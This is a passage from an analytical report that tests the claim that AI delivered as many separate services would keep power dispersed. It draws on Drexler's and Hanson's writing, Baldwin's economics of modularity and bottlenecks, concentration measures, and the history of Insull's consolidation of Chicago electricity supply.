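# Modular Technologies That Consolidated: Electricity, Telephones, Operating Systems, Cloud and the Web as Precedents for AI Services

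## The claim that AI built as separate services spreads power

Electricity supply, the telephone, the personal computer, cloud computing (renting computers over the internet) and the web all consist of parts that different firms can design, make and replace independently. In an electricity supply, for example, the generator, the transmission line and the lamp can each come from a different company. Yet in all five technologies, a few firms came to control some part that everyone else needed. Some writers expect advanced AI to arrive as many separate services from many suppliers, rather than as one all-purpose system from one laboratory. This history gives reason to doubt that separate services would keep power over AI spread out.

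In this report, a *module* is a part of a system that people can design, make or replace separately, as long as it follows the system's interfaces. An *interface* is the set of fixed rules for connecting one module to another, such as a plug standard, a protocol or a programming interface. A *layer* is a set of modules that do the same job in a system and compete with one another; chips form one layer of a computer and operating systems form another. *Concentration* is the degree to which a few firms supply one layer, measured by market share. *Control* is the ability to set the terms on which others use a part of the system, including whether they can use it at all. Concentration and control often go together, but not always.

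### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account of AI as services. Eric Drexler was responding to a view common at the time, that advanced AI would be a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. An *AI service* is a bounded task that an AI system performs for users or for other systems. Drexler's main example is translation, where the task ends once the system has put a text into another language. To translate well, a system might need deep knowledge of chemistry or history, and it might surpass every human translator and still do nothing but translate.

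Drexler argues that a collection of bounded services could add up to general intelligence, because general intelligence amounts to the ability to develop new capabilities. Developing a capability is a series of tasks: working out what people want, then designing, training, testing, monitoring and upgrading a system. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, like any others. A collection that includes the service of developing new services can then expand to cover any task for which there is demand, even though no single service can do everything. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) plays the role of "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). Agents still exist in this picture, as one kind of product.

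Services also use other services. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a small example in which one service supplies a model of the world, another plans and a third makes decisions. Drexler takes the organizing principle from software engineering, where functions are divided among modules and what a module does is kept separate from how it does it, so that its users depend only on the interface. He was mostly interested in the safety benefits. If several independent systems can propose a design and others can criticize and test it, nobody has to trust any one of them.

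In a short section of the 2019 report, Drexler argued that the services model is compatible with both strong and weak centralization of ownership. AI research was then spread across many independent groups, and Drexler thought it could stay that way. But he also thought that automating research would probably increase the advantages of proprietary tools and large corporate resources, and that steeply accelerating progress could open wide gaps between a leader and everyone else. He described organizational centralization and the architecture of tasks as "only loosely coupled". In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admiring guide to the later essays, Owen Cotton-Barratt notes that Drexler says little about the trend towards models so large that only a few players can compete, or about how much economic concentration to expect.

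Drexler's later writing leans further towards dispersal. The central idea of *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) is that large general models will increasingly act as coordinators, which hand out work to smaller specialized models, and part of the case is arithmetic. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size:

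training cost ∝ parameters × text ∝ parameters²

A model a tenth of the size therefore takes about a hundredth as much computation to build. The computation needed for one model with 500 billion parameters would be enough for 100 models with 50 billion each, or for 10,000 with 5 billion each, which together would have a hundred times as many parameters as the single large model. Drexler adds that building a good specialist also takes expertise, which is found in hospitals, universities and engineering departments rather than in AI companies. He expects participation to broaden as AI systems help these experts build models.

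The arithmetic suggests that a newcomer could afford to build *something*. It doesn't show who would build the 10,000 specialists, since whoever can afford the large model could also train all the small ones. The coordinator would also still be large. One of Drexler's examples is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a single language model directs 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Many people made those tools and databases, but all the work passes through one model. Drexler acknowledges a version of this problem, warning that a model specialized in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having few capabilities of its own.

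*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis by Drexler, describes AI as "a resource, not a thing". In this framework, competing models draft plans, people choose among the plans, and specialized systems carry out bounded tasks with limited authority and budgets. But if AI is a resource, someone holds it. Drexler had already raised this issue in the 2018 talk, where he worried less about whether organizations could build well-behaved AI than about whether the organizations' own aims matched everyone else's.

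### Hanson's reply

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson connected the services model to a much older argument about firms. "Lumpy" describes things that have to come in large pieces. Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely lumpy, so one small AI system is unlikely to improve itself so suddenly that it gets far ahead of the rest of the world. On his reading, Drexler makes a similar argument about tasks. If useful tasks come in small pieces, separate firms can often supply them, and no piece has enough scope to be dangerous. Drexler's critics think that some tasks form large natural lumps and would be done much less efficiently if split up.

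Hanson compares the expectation of one giant AI to a prediction by Marx and Engels. They predicted that under capitalism one main monopolist would take over each industry, and that these monopolists would then merge into a few giants that ran everything. Economists have since studied what makes firms large, often under the label "make versus buy". A firm tends to make for itself the things that need tight coordination with its core decisions, or that are hard to contract out. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson writes that most scholars therefore don't expect unregulated firms to become huge, and that people who expect one giant unstructured AI are repeating old mistakes about firms and software.

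Anyone who fears very large AI companies should, in Hanson's view, work on the other things that encourage size in the technology sector:

- incentives to form patent pools, in which firms combine their patents;
- the fixed costs of complying with regulation, which weigh less on a big firm;
- taxes and rules that fall on exchanges between firms but not on the same exchanges within a firm;
- a lack of common-carrier rules, which oblige a business to serve all comers, in new network industries.

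This is a good reply to the fear that one company will end up running everything, but a weaker reply to the narrower worry that one company will be the only supplier of something nearly every firm needs. The make-or-buy literature explains how many tasks a firm will take in-house, not how many rivals sell any one of those tasks. Even an economy with millions of firms, most of them small, can have such a supplier. Hanson comes close to granting this with the last item on his list, because a duty to serve all comers matters most where customers can't easily go elsewhere.

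### The argument in four premises

Neither Drexler nor Hanson sets out step by step how separate services would lead to dispersed power, and Drexler's remark about loose coupling suggests some doubt that they would. The inference is still an easy one to make. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Firms can build advanced AI competitively as separate services.
2. Separate services make entry easy, because a newcomer has to build only one of them.
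3. Easy entry keeps suppliers many in every layer that matters.
4. Many suppliers means dispersed control.

Premise 1 is a claim about engineering, and experts disagree about it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo objected that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly, and that if many services need the same underlying faculties, merging them would be more efficient. The dispute continues. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes modular specialization as a substitute for ever larger general models, while *Position* (2026), which also favours systems of coordinated agents, concedes that most AI research centres on monolithic models.

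The history of electricity or telephones can't show whether a set of AI services can match a single general model on quality and cost. We can study those systems as modular precedents only because engineers had already shown that they worked in parts. If premise 1 is false, the argument fails regardless of the precedents.

The precedents can test the other three premises, which concern what firms and customers do once a system comes in parts. The evidence on premise 2 is whether new firms entered the market when they had to build only one module, and how much it cost them to enter.

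The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is weak because of the word "every". Having ten thousand suppliers of applications doesn't make up for having only one supplier of something that all the applications run on. A *bottleneck* is a module that the system cannot do without and for which users have no good substitute, and economists have a theory of how one arises in a modular system. A single bottleneck makes premise 3 false, however many suppliers the other layers have.

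Premise 4 can fail even where premise 3 holds. Suppose twenty firms make a component, but all of them connect it through an interface that one company owns. The layer has many suppliers, yet that company can change the terms for all of them. Conversely, a sole supplier with a legal duty to serve everyone on equal terms has less control than its market share suggests.

The five technologies were chosen because they consolidated. They are enough to refute a general rule that modular systems keep many suppliers, but finding out how often the rule fails, or why, would require comparing them with modular systems that stayed dispersed.

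### Four things that "decentralized" can mean

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "decentralized", which people use for at least four properties. A system has a *modular design* if it is built from separate modules. It has *open interfaces* if anyone may read and implement the rules for connecting modules without a rival's permission. It is *physically scattered* if its machines are in many places. It has *dispersed ownership* if the modules in each layer have many independent owners.

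A fleet of self-driving cars, which Drexler uses as an example for other purposes, can be modular and widely scattered while one company controls its software. Inside each car, separate modules for perception, planning and guidance provide services to one another. The cars drive in many cities, yet one company may keep the interfaces private and own the software in every car. Drexler gives a reason to expect central development, which is that a developer that pools data from the whole fleet can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. A rival with fifty cars can't collect that much data, so the scattered equipment helps the central company. Selling the cars to private buyers would spread ownership of the cars, but the company would still own the software.

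Drexler describes the shift to orchestrated AI as "from centralized to distributed". *Orchestrating Intelligence* associates this phrase with specialized components and explicit interfaces, which are features of modular design. An explicit interface need not be open, and a single firm can own every component. Of the four properties, dispersed ownership comes closest to the dispersed control that the argument is meant to show, but the example of the twenty firms shows that the two aren't quite the same.

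### Measuring concentration

Whether a layer has "many" suppliers is partly a matter of counting, but a bare count misleads when one firm is far larger than the others. Economists and competition authorities therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring market shares makes large firms count for much more than small ones. Ten firms with 10% each give an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. In a layer where one firm has 55%, another 31% and a third 9%, those three contribute 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067, and the remaining 5% can add at most 25 points. A complete monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is ten in the first case and about two and a half in the second.

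The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. ION Analytics illustrated this threshold with a merger that takes a market from six equal firms to five. Six equal firms score about 1,670, and if two of them merge and keep their combined share, the score rises to about 2,220. At the start of the second Trump administration, the agencies decided to keep using the guidelines, The Global Legal Post reported.

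The threshold is a convention for deciding which mergers deserve scrutiny, not the point at which a market stops being competitive. The score also depends heavily on how broadly one defines the layer. A company with a small share of all software may have most of the market for one kind of software that other firms can't do without. And the index measures only concentration. The twenty firms that depend on one company's interface would score 500 if their shares were equal, far below the threshold, but that company could still set the terms for all of them.

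## What splitting a system into modules does to competition

When a product has separable parts, outsiders can improve one part without rebuilding the rest, so new firms enter the market. But competition among the makers of most parts also raises what customers will pay for any part that still has a single maker. Both effects can occur together in the same industry. Carliss Baldwin of Harvard Business School has done much of the research on them.

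### Fixed interfaces and outside experiments

*Design Rules* (2000), which Baldwin wrote with Kim Clark, explains how the computer industry went from near-monopoly under IBM to a large group of specialised firms. The "design rules" are decisions about interfaces that designers make before anyone works on the modules. A designer who respects them can change anything inside a module without consulting the people who make the others. Baldwin and Clark describe this freedom as a set of options, in the financial sense of a right, but not an obligation, to do something. In a passage quoted in Nottingham's *Modularity* (2024), they write that many people can take up these options "without the permission of any central architect or planner".

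The main case is the IBM System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s. IBM standardized the connections between the processor and devices such as disk drives, and other companies began making devices that used them. *Design Rules: Past and Future* (Baldwin, 2023) reports that 12 new subindustries appeared between 1965 and 1975. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole computers.

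IBM had not invited these rivals. It claimed to own the connection points, but their designs were too simple to patent, so IBM could sue only after a rival had attached its device. The courts eventually sided mostly with IBM, but by then the newcomers were well established and customers expected open interfaces. The episode supports the premise that modules make entry easy, at least where an incumbent can't close the interface in time.

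### The option arithmetic

Baldwin and Clark also tried to measure what the freedom to experiment is worth. Suppose a team redesigns a whole computer. The result may be better or worse than the existing machine, and the difference in value, X, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the new design is worse, the firm discards it and keeps the old one. Before subtracting the cost of the attempt, the redesign is therefore worth the average of X with every negative outcome replaced by zero:

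E[max(X, 0)] = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40s

Now divide the computer into N equal modules whose redesigns succeed or fail independently, and keep the total uncertainty the same. The variances of independent quantities add up, so each module has a variance of s²/N and a standard deviation of s/√N. The firm can accept or reject each new module separately, which makes the whole set worth

N × 0.40 × s/√N = 0.40s × √N

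With four modules, each redesign has a standard deviation of 0.5s and is worth 0.20s, so the four together are worth 0.80s, twice as much as the single attempt. The gain comes from being able to keep the good modules and reject the bad ones. If a new processor is bad enough to make a firm abandon a whole-system redesign, the firm also loses an excellent new disk drive, whereas in a modular system it can keep the drive and go back to the old processor.

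Several teams can also try the same module. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (2002), Baldwin and Clark's follow-up to *Design Rules*, treats the value of parallel attempts as the expected best of k outcomes. With the old design as a fallback, one attempt is worth 0.40 standard deviations, two are worth 0.68 and ten are worth about 1.54. In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as a comparable one-piece system. If value grew only with the square root of the number of modules, reaching 25 times would take 625 modules, but their calculation also counts the many experiments that designers can run on each module.

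Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, set out the assumptions behind these results:

- the value of each module's redesign follows a normal distribution;
- the modules' values are uncorrelated;
- a module's variance is proportional to its size, measured by the number of design tasks;
- splitting the system doesn't change the distribution of its total value.

They object most to the assumption that modules are uncorrelated, which matters a great deal. If every pair of modules has a correlation of ρ, the multiplier falls from √N to √(N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)). With a correlation of 0.5, four modules are worth about 0.50s instead of 0.80s, and no number of modules can raise the value above about 0.56s. With perfect correlation, the gain disappears. Modules might be correlated because they all depend on whether customers want the new kind of machine.

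Modularity also has drawbacks. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (2002), another paper by Baldwin and Clark, subtracts the cost of creating the architecture from the value of the options. A system can also have too many modules. In the simulations in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, designs that were split too finely cycled without improving. The method is also hard to apply because nobody knows s. Engineers who tried to use it kept asking where to get s, and Baldwin concedes that there was no good answer, because designs have no history of market prices from which to estimate it. The calculation is therefore better evidence that splitting a system can add value than of how much value it adds.

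The formula does not depend on who owns the modules, so four teams inside one company would get the same 0.80s as four separate companies. Baldwin and Clark got from modular designs to many suppliers by assuming that the boundaries between firms tend to follow the boundaries between modules, a pattern known as *mirroring*. Baldwin later wrote that they had made this assumption "without much thought", and accepted the criticism that their evidence for it was a single case. She and Lyra Colfer went on to examine 142 cases and found mirroring in about two-thirds of them.

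### A module with only one supplier

Baldwin's *Design Rules, Volume 2* (2024) focuses more on who profits from a modular system. In a draft chapter of the book, *Capturing Value via Strategic Bottlenecks in Digital Exchange Platforms*, Baldwin (2021) argues that the way to capture value in any large technical system is to control a component that is both essential and unique, which she calls a *strategic bottleneck*. A bottleneck of this kind would make premise 3 false.

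Engineers more often use "bottleneck" for a component whose poor performance or short supply holds back the rest. Hannah and Eisenhardt (2016), in *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks*, give the example of home solar power in the United States, where a lack of affordable loans for customers at first limited growth. A technical bottleneck can become a strategic one if a single firm solves the problem and nobody else can copy the solution.

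A component gives its owner much power only if it is both essential and unique. In Baldwin's example of a basic cake, flour is essential and icing is optional. A miller still has little power over bakers if other mills sell flour. The only maker of a particular icing also has little power, because a cake without icing is still a cake. In another draft chapter, *Capturing value by controlling bottlenecks in open platform systems*, Baldwin argues that the owners of components that are both unique and essential will divide the surplus among themselves.

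Suppose a system is worth 100 to its buyer and needs five modules, each of which costs 10 to make. That leaves a surplus of 50 for the buyer and the suppliers to share. Ten firms make each of the first four modules, and competition forces them to sell at cost. The buyer therefore pays 40 for those four and would pay up to 60 for the last one. If only one firm makes it, that firm can charge 60 and take the entire surplus. It could still do so if each of the other modules had a hundred makers instead of ten.

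Even a worse substitute for the fifth module changes the result. If competing firms sell an alternative at its cost of 10, but a system that uses it is worth only 80, the buyer would come out 30 ahead with the alternative (80 − 50). The original supplier therefore has to leave the buyer at least 30. It can charge no more than 30, so its profit falls from 50 to 20, the difference in value between the two systems. The table gives this case and three others.

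| Alternative to the fifth module | Highest price the original supplier can charge | Its profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 |
| Sold at 10, system worth 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Sold at 10, system worth 95 | 15 | 5 |
| Sold at 10, system worth 80, buyer must spend 15 to switch | 45 | 35 |

The alternative can have this effect without winning any sales, but it must be credible, meaning that the buyer could get it at a known cost and within a tolerable time. The last row shows why suppliers like switching costs. Baldwin describes how online platforms publish programming interfaces and encourage customers to build them into their own software. A customer who would have to rewrite that software to leave has a reason to stay, even if a rival's service is just as good.

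The example is simpler than a real market because it has only one buyer, whose valuation the seller knows. With many buyers, a price of 60 would drive away everyone who values the system at less than 100, so a real sole supplier usually charges less or loses sales, and doesn't get the whole surplus. The example also has only one module with a sole supplier. If two modules each had one, how the suppliers split the 50 would depend on bargaining.

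### Christensen's claim about where profit goes

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor known for the theory of disruptive innovation, tried to predict *which* layer would be profitable. He explained his idea in a March 2004 talk at a conference on open-source software, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014).

Christensen argued that in the early decades of computing, no computer was good enough for its users. Standard interfaces restrict what engineers can do, so a machine made of standard parts would have performed worse than one whose maker designed all the parts together. The profit went to the firm that designed the whole system. By his figures, IBM had 70% of the market and 95% of the industry's profit, while its suppliers made almost nothing.

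Later, when computers had become better than most customers needed, customers cared more about getting exactly the machine they wanted, quickly, and modular designs were better at that. But a designer at Compaq who wanted to beat Dell could only add a faster processor or a bigger disk, and Dell could buy the same parts from the same suppliers. Assembled computers had become a commodity, which customers choose on price because every seller's version is much the same. The profit moved to the makers of the parts that determined performance, which IBM had bought from other companies for its personal computer while keeping the assembly for itself.

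Christensen's general claim is that when one layer becomes a commodity, an adjacent layer stops being one. *The Innovator's Solution*, his 2003 book with Michael Raynor, calls this the "law of conservation of attractive profits". Every's *Finding Power* points out that it is also called the "law of conservation of modularity". That name is closer to the engineering argument, which is that where two layers meet, one has to adapt so that the other can perform as well as possible. Application developers had to fit their programs around Windows because Microsoft would not let them alter it. Anyone may modify Linux, so developers can fit it around the application. On this view, free operating systems help move profit up a layer rather than remove it from software, for example to Google's search engine, which runs on Linux.

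The five-module example shows why profit might move like this. Suppose the first four modules sell for 15 each, of which 5 is profit. The buyer spends 60 on them and will pay at most 40 for the fifth, so its sole supplier makes a profit of 30. Competition then pushes the price of the first four down to 10 each. The buyer will now pay up to 60 for the fifth, and its supplier's profit rises to 50. The sole supplier gains the 20 in profit that the other suppliers lose, and the buyer still pays 100 in total.

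But "conservation" is too strong a word, because there may not always be a protected layer. If rivals also start to make the fifth module, its price falls to 10, and the whole 50 goes to the buyer. The example shows that if one layer is protected, cheaper parts elsewhere make it more valuable.

Christensen's forecasts are also a reason to be cautious about his theory. In the 2004 talk he expected mobile phones to become modular, because handsets already had more features than people could use. In 2007, according to Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, he predicted that the iPhone would not succeed. Apple designed the iPhone's hardware and operating system together, and it was a huge success. It's hard to say in advance when a product is "good enough", and without that judgement we can't use the theory to identify the profitable layer.

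### When platform owners invite outsiders and when they absorb them

A *platform* is a set of core modules and interfaces on which other modules depend. A *complement* is a product that makes another product more valuable. A platform's owner decides which complements to leave to outside firms, and sometimes does best by letting in as many of those firms as possible.

Suppose outside firms invent an optional sixth module for the system in the example. It adds 20 to the system's value, costs 5 to make, and several firms sell it at cost. The owner of the fifth module can then raise its price from 60 to 75, capturing the full gain of 15 from an invention it didn't pay for. The outsiders also pay for the attempts that fail. Inviting them is most attractive when the owner can't tell which complements customers will want, because many cheap and varied experiments are then worth more than a few expensive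 ones. Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, contrasts platforms with production in steps, such as steelmaking, where the slowest step limits the whole plant's output. More options and more risk make a platform more valuable, but more variation in any one step tends to reduce a plant's output, so production in steps favours a single firm that can manage all the steps together.

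The owner has more reason to build or buy a complement in four situations.

If outsiders supply too little of a complement, or supply it badly, customers want less of the platform. Hannah and Eisenhardt cite earlier research in which firms began supplying such components themselves so that shortages or poor quality would not hold back their own products.

**The complement also has a sole supplier.** Suppose 100 potential buyers value a two-part system at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100, after costs. One firm that owned both parts would charge 50, sell 50 systems and earn 2,500. If different firms own the parts and set their prices separately, each charges about 33. The system then costs about 67, only 33 people buy it, and the two firms together earn about 2,222. Each firm ignores how its own price reduces the other's sales. The economist Augustin Cournot worked out this effect in 1838.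 Because of it, a merger between the two firms can increase their joint profit and lower the price.

**The complement could become a bottleneck.** A firm that starts with one feature may end up controlling something every customer needs. Baldwin writes that platform owners can watch young companies to acquire complementary technologies that might become strategic bottlenecks. Such a purchase may do nothing for customers, unlike a merger that removes a double markup, because its purpose can be to prevent a future rival from gaining bargaining power.

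**The two parts have to work very closely together.** On a large online marketplace, search, advertising, pricing and prediction all have to respond within milliseconds, and a change to one affects the others. Baldwin argues that a single company can coordinate them better than several companies linked by contracts. Nottingham (2024), in *Platform Advantages*, adds that much of this pressure comes from the business model. These processes mostly serve advertising, so a service that didn't sell advertisements in real time would have less need for a single company to run them all.

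An outside maker's ability to resist a platform owner's demands depends on whether its product has other uses. *Distinguishing between Platforms and Ecosystems* (Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer, 2020) separates generic complements, such as tea bags, which work with any kettle, from specific ones, such as Nespresso capsules, which are made for Nespresso machines. If a platform owner raises its fees, a firm that makes a generic complement can take it elsewhere, but a firm that designed its product around that platform would lose most of its investment by leaving. Platform owners can exploit this only to a point, because outside firms that expect to have their products copied or their margins squeezed will invest less.

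### Counting suppliers and finding who can refuse

The system with five modules has 41 suppliers: ten for each of the first four modules and one for the fifth. If each module counts equally, the sole supplier of the fifth has a 20% share and each of the others has 2%, so the HHI is 400 + 160 = 560, far below the 1,800 threshold. Measured by revenue, with the fifth module selling for 60, the HHI is 3,640. For the fifth module alone, it is 10,000. All three figures are correct, but counting modules equally hides the bottleneck at the fifth module.

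*Competition in Modular Clusters* (Baldwin and Woodard, 2007) counts more than 1,500 publicly traded firms in the computer industry in 2005. But many of those firms built on interfaces that anyone could use and one company owned, such as the instruction set of Intel's chips or the programming interfaces of Windows. Baldwin and Woodard call these open but proprietary standards. In their model, such standards leave one layer a monopoly while firms compete in the others.

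In their model, prices can't reliably identify a bottleneck either. When several firms compete in every layer of a system, no single firm can deny customers a working system, but if there are many layers, the whole system can still cost as much as it would from a single monopolist. Competition within each layer pushes prices down, but firms also ignore how their prices affect sales in the other layers, as in Cournot's example, and that pushes prices up.

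Who could do so depends on whether the system works without a supplier's module, what customers could use instead, how long switching would take and what it would cost, and whether the law allows the supplier to refuse to sell. Bottlenecks don't always last. Baldwin lists several ways rivals can destroy one: they can offer a substitute, work out how the module functions and copy it, design a system that avoids it, or absorb it into a larger bottleneck of their own. Until one of these happens, customers refused by one of the first 40 suppliers can buy the same module from nine others, but they can't build a working system if the maker of the fifth module refuses to sell.

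## Electricity: economies of scale and shared load

In the 1880s, a hotel or factory could refuse an electricity company's terms and generate its own power. If it already ran a steam engine, it only had to attach a generator to it. Over the next fifty years, generating their own power became too expensive for most customers, and those who stopped came to depend on whichever company owned the wires in their street.

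### Generators in basements and stables

*The Electric City* (Platt, 1991), a history of electricity supply in Chicago, lists 89 generators that the local Edison company sold between 1882 and 1887, nearly all for customers' own premises. John Doane, a tea merchant, had one installed in the stable behind his mansion. He spent $7,000 to $8,000 on the system and shared it with two neighbours.

The alternative was a *central station*, which generates electricity for many customers. Thomas Edison opened one in New York in 1882, and Chicago followed a few years later. These stations sent out direct current, which flows one way around a circuit, at the low voltage that lamps needed, and much of the energy turned into heat in the cables. Thicker cables reduce this loss, but a cable twice as long needs twice the cross-section to keep the loss the same, and so four times as much copper. The price of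 copper therefore kept a station's customers within about half a mile.

A company also needed a franchise from the city before it could run wires along the streets. Chicago's aldermen granted many of these, including some to shell companies they had set up themselves in the hope that an existing utility would buy them out. When Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary, moved to Chicago in 1892 to run the Chicago Edison Company, its station was one of about 20, by PBS's count. Within ten years he had a near-monopoly of central-station service, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago. Bradley's *The Origins of Political Electricity* reports that some 45 firms had the legal right to serve the city in 1907, but given Insull's near-monopoly, most of them probably had little more than that right.

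Private plants far outnumbered central stations. The Bureau of the Census' *Central Electric Light and Power Stations 1907* (1910) counted 3,620 central stations in 1902 and 4,714 in 1907, and put the number of private plants at 50,000 in 1902. It estimated 65,000 private plants for 1907 by assuming that they had multiplied as fast as central stations. In Chicago, at least, the growth of private plants was slowing, as customers installed 121 in 1900 and only 17 in 1910.

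Much of this equipment was modular. A customer could buy an engine, a generator, lamps and motors separately, as long as the voltage and type of current matched. The wires were harder to duplicate, because a second company could reach the same customers only by digging up the street again or hanging more cables over it. Nobody could store much electricity cheaply, so a station had to generate exactly what its customers were using at every moment, and each customer's habits affected the cost of serving the rest.

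### Larger machines and cheaper fuel

Edison's first stations had almost no cost advantage over private plants. Each generator in New York could light at most 700 bulbs and needed its own steam engine, so serving ten times as many customers would have taken ten times as many machines.

The capacity of Chicago's generating units grew from 160 kilowatts in 1887 to 3,500 in 1902 and 35,000 in 1915, according to Insull's *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution* (1916). Larger machines waste less fuel, partly because they have less surface through which heat can escape relative to the volume of steam they hold. If every dimension doubles, the volume rises eightfold but the surface only fourfold.

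A large station could also justify a better site. In 1894 Insull moved generation out of the business district to the bank of the Chicago River, where cold water could condense the used steam. Condensing steam creates a vacuum, which gets more work out of the same coal. The old station had burned 10 to 14 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour (the energy a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour), and the new one burned 3 to 5.

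By 1902 the piston engines that drove the generators had reached a practical size limit, because bigger ones shook their foundations too violently. In a steam turbine, steam spins a shaft directly, but the turbines then on sale were small. The manufacturer, General Electric, proposed that Chicago try a 1,000-kilowatt turbine, but Insull demanded 5,000 kilowatts. General Electric agreed to take the machine back if it failed, and Insull agreed to pay for installing it. The turbine started in 1903 and worked. Within a few years Insull scrapped his first four turbines for 12,000-kilowatt models that burned about a third less coal. Scrapping them cost more than a million dollars, which he thought the savings repaid in about three years. A neighbourhood station could not have afforded to risk the first installation or to scrap four turbines so soon.

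U.S. power stations used 92,500 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel per kilowatt-hour in 1902 and 20,700 in 1932. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so the share of the fuel's energy that stations turned into electricity was about 4% in 1902, rising to about 16% in 1932. Some of that gain came from better design, so these figures overstate the effect of size alone. But the best designs came in large sizes, which small stations couldn't easily adopt.

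Platt reports, however, that in the 1890s even the riverside station could not undercut the private plants, despite its fuel savings. Interest on the money borrowed to build the system made up about 70% of the company's expenses, and burning less coal did not reduce it. The company had spent the borrowed money before it sold any electricity, much as an AI company pays to train a model before it can sell the model's services.

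### Load factor

To spread the interest over more sales, Insull needed customers who would use the machinery when it would otherwise be idle. Engineers measure this with the *load factor*, which is the average demand over a period divided by the highest demand in that period:

load factor = average demand ÷ peak demand

Suppose an office uses 100 kilowatts from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and a theatre uses 100 kilowatts from 7 p.m. to midnight. Together they use 1,500 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 62.5 kilowatts. If each has its own generator, they need 200 kilowatts of capacity between them, and their combined load factor is 62.5 ÷ 200, or 31%. A station that serves both needs only 100 kilowatts, because the two never draw power at the same time. Its load factor is 62.5%, and its machinery costs half as much per kilowatt-hour.

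The saving depends on timing. If the theatre opened at 5 p.m., the two would overlap for an hour and the shared station would need 200 kilowatts, so it would save no capacity.

Insull gave real load factors for Chicago customers in an 1898 lecture to engineering students, printed as Scientific American Supplement's *The Development Of The Central Station Part 3*. He had no figure for theatres. The office-building figure follows from his remark that a large dry-goods store used the company's investment seven times as long as an office building did. The last column of the table assumes that a kilowatt of capacity costs $30 a year in interest and depreciation.

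| Customer | Load factor | Equivalent hours a year at full demand | Capital cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office building | about 3.6% | 315 | 9.5 cents |
| Small fancy-goods shop | 7% | 613 | 4.9 cents |
| Large dry-goods store | 25% | 2,190 | 1.4 cents |
| Motors and machinery | 35% | 3,066 | 1.0 cents |
| All-night restaurant | 48% | 4,205 | 0.7 cents |

On these figures, equipping the office costs more than 13 times as much per unit sold as equipping the restaurant. Insull said a company selling at cost would have to charge its worst customer over four times as much per unit as its best. His ratio is smaller because it also includes running costs, which vary less between customers.

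The table treats each customer as if it had its own generator, but customers who share generators need less capacity in total. In about 1910, Insull's company surveyed a block of 193 apartments, of which 175 had electricity. The apartments' separate peaks added up to about three times their highest combined demand, because people didn't all switch on their lights at once.

Insull priced electricity on this basis with the help of a new meter he found in England, which recorded each customer's highest demand as well as total consumption. Customers paid a high price for a first block of units, whose size depended on their own peak, and a much lower price for everything beyond it. The first charge covered the machinery kept ready for them, and the second covered fuel and other running costs. The average household's rate fell by 32% in 1898. A large building's bill was now split between fixed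 and running costs, roughly as the cost of a private plant was, so its owner could easily compare the two.

The best customers turned out to be street railways, which ran all day. Insull offered them power at less than a cent per kilowatt-hour on top of a fixed annual charge. In return, the first railway to sign guaranteed to pay for at least as much electricity as a 35% load factor would require. By 1907, railways took 56% of his companies' output. They were not ideal partners for lighting, because the evening rush hour came just as people turned on their lamps. Even so, the system's load factor rose from 30% to 40% between 1898 and 1908, which would have cut the capital cost per kilowatt-hour by a quarter. (Insull's 1898 lecture gives higher figures, 48% in December and nearly 60% in May, but they describe single days, without the difference between summer and winter.)

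Private plants survived longer than these advantages might suggest. A building that needed a boiler for winter heating could generate electricity with the same steam, so Insull set up a company to sell steam heat through pipes under the business district. Distribution costs also limited how cheaply a central station could sell its power, as H. S. Knowlton pointed out in a 1907 article that Giberson quotes. Insull estimated that in 1916 his company had 338,000 kilowatts of light and power business and private plants in the city had 264,500.

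He believed that supplying all the power Chicago used, including its steam railroads, would raise his load factor from about 40% to between 50% and 60% and cut the cost of carrying the investment by a third. The capital cost per unit would fall by about a third only at 60%, the top of his range. At 50%, it would fall by a fifth.

### How converters joined the local systems

A station that could supply customers only within half a mile would have gained little from large turbines or pooled demand. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, removed that limit because a transformer can raise or lower its voltage. At ten times the voltage, a cable carries the same power with a tenth of the current. The heat lost in the cable is proportional to the square of the current, so the loss falls to a hundredth.

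But Chicago's older districts had lamps, motors and wires designed for direct current. Replacing all of it would have been expensive, and the *rotary converter*, which turns alternating current into direct current, made this unnecessary. In 1897 Insull's company began sending alternating current from the riverside station to a smaller one on Twenty-seventh Street, where converters changed it for local use. The company transmitted at 2,250 volts at first and raised this to 9,000 in 1900, using the same cables. Other machines raised the frequency of alternating current from 25 to 60 cycles a second for districts that used the higher frequency.

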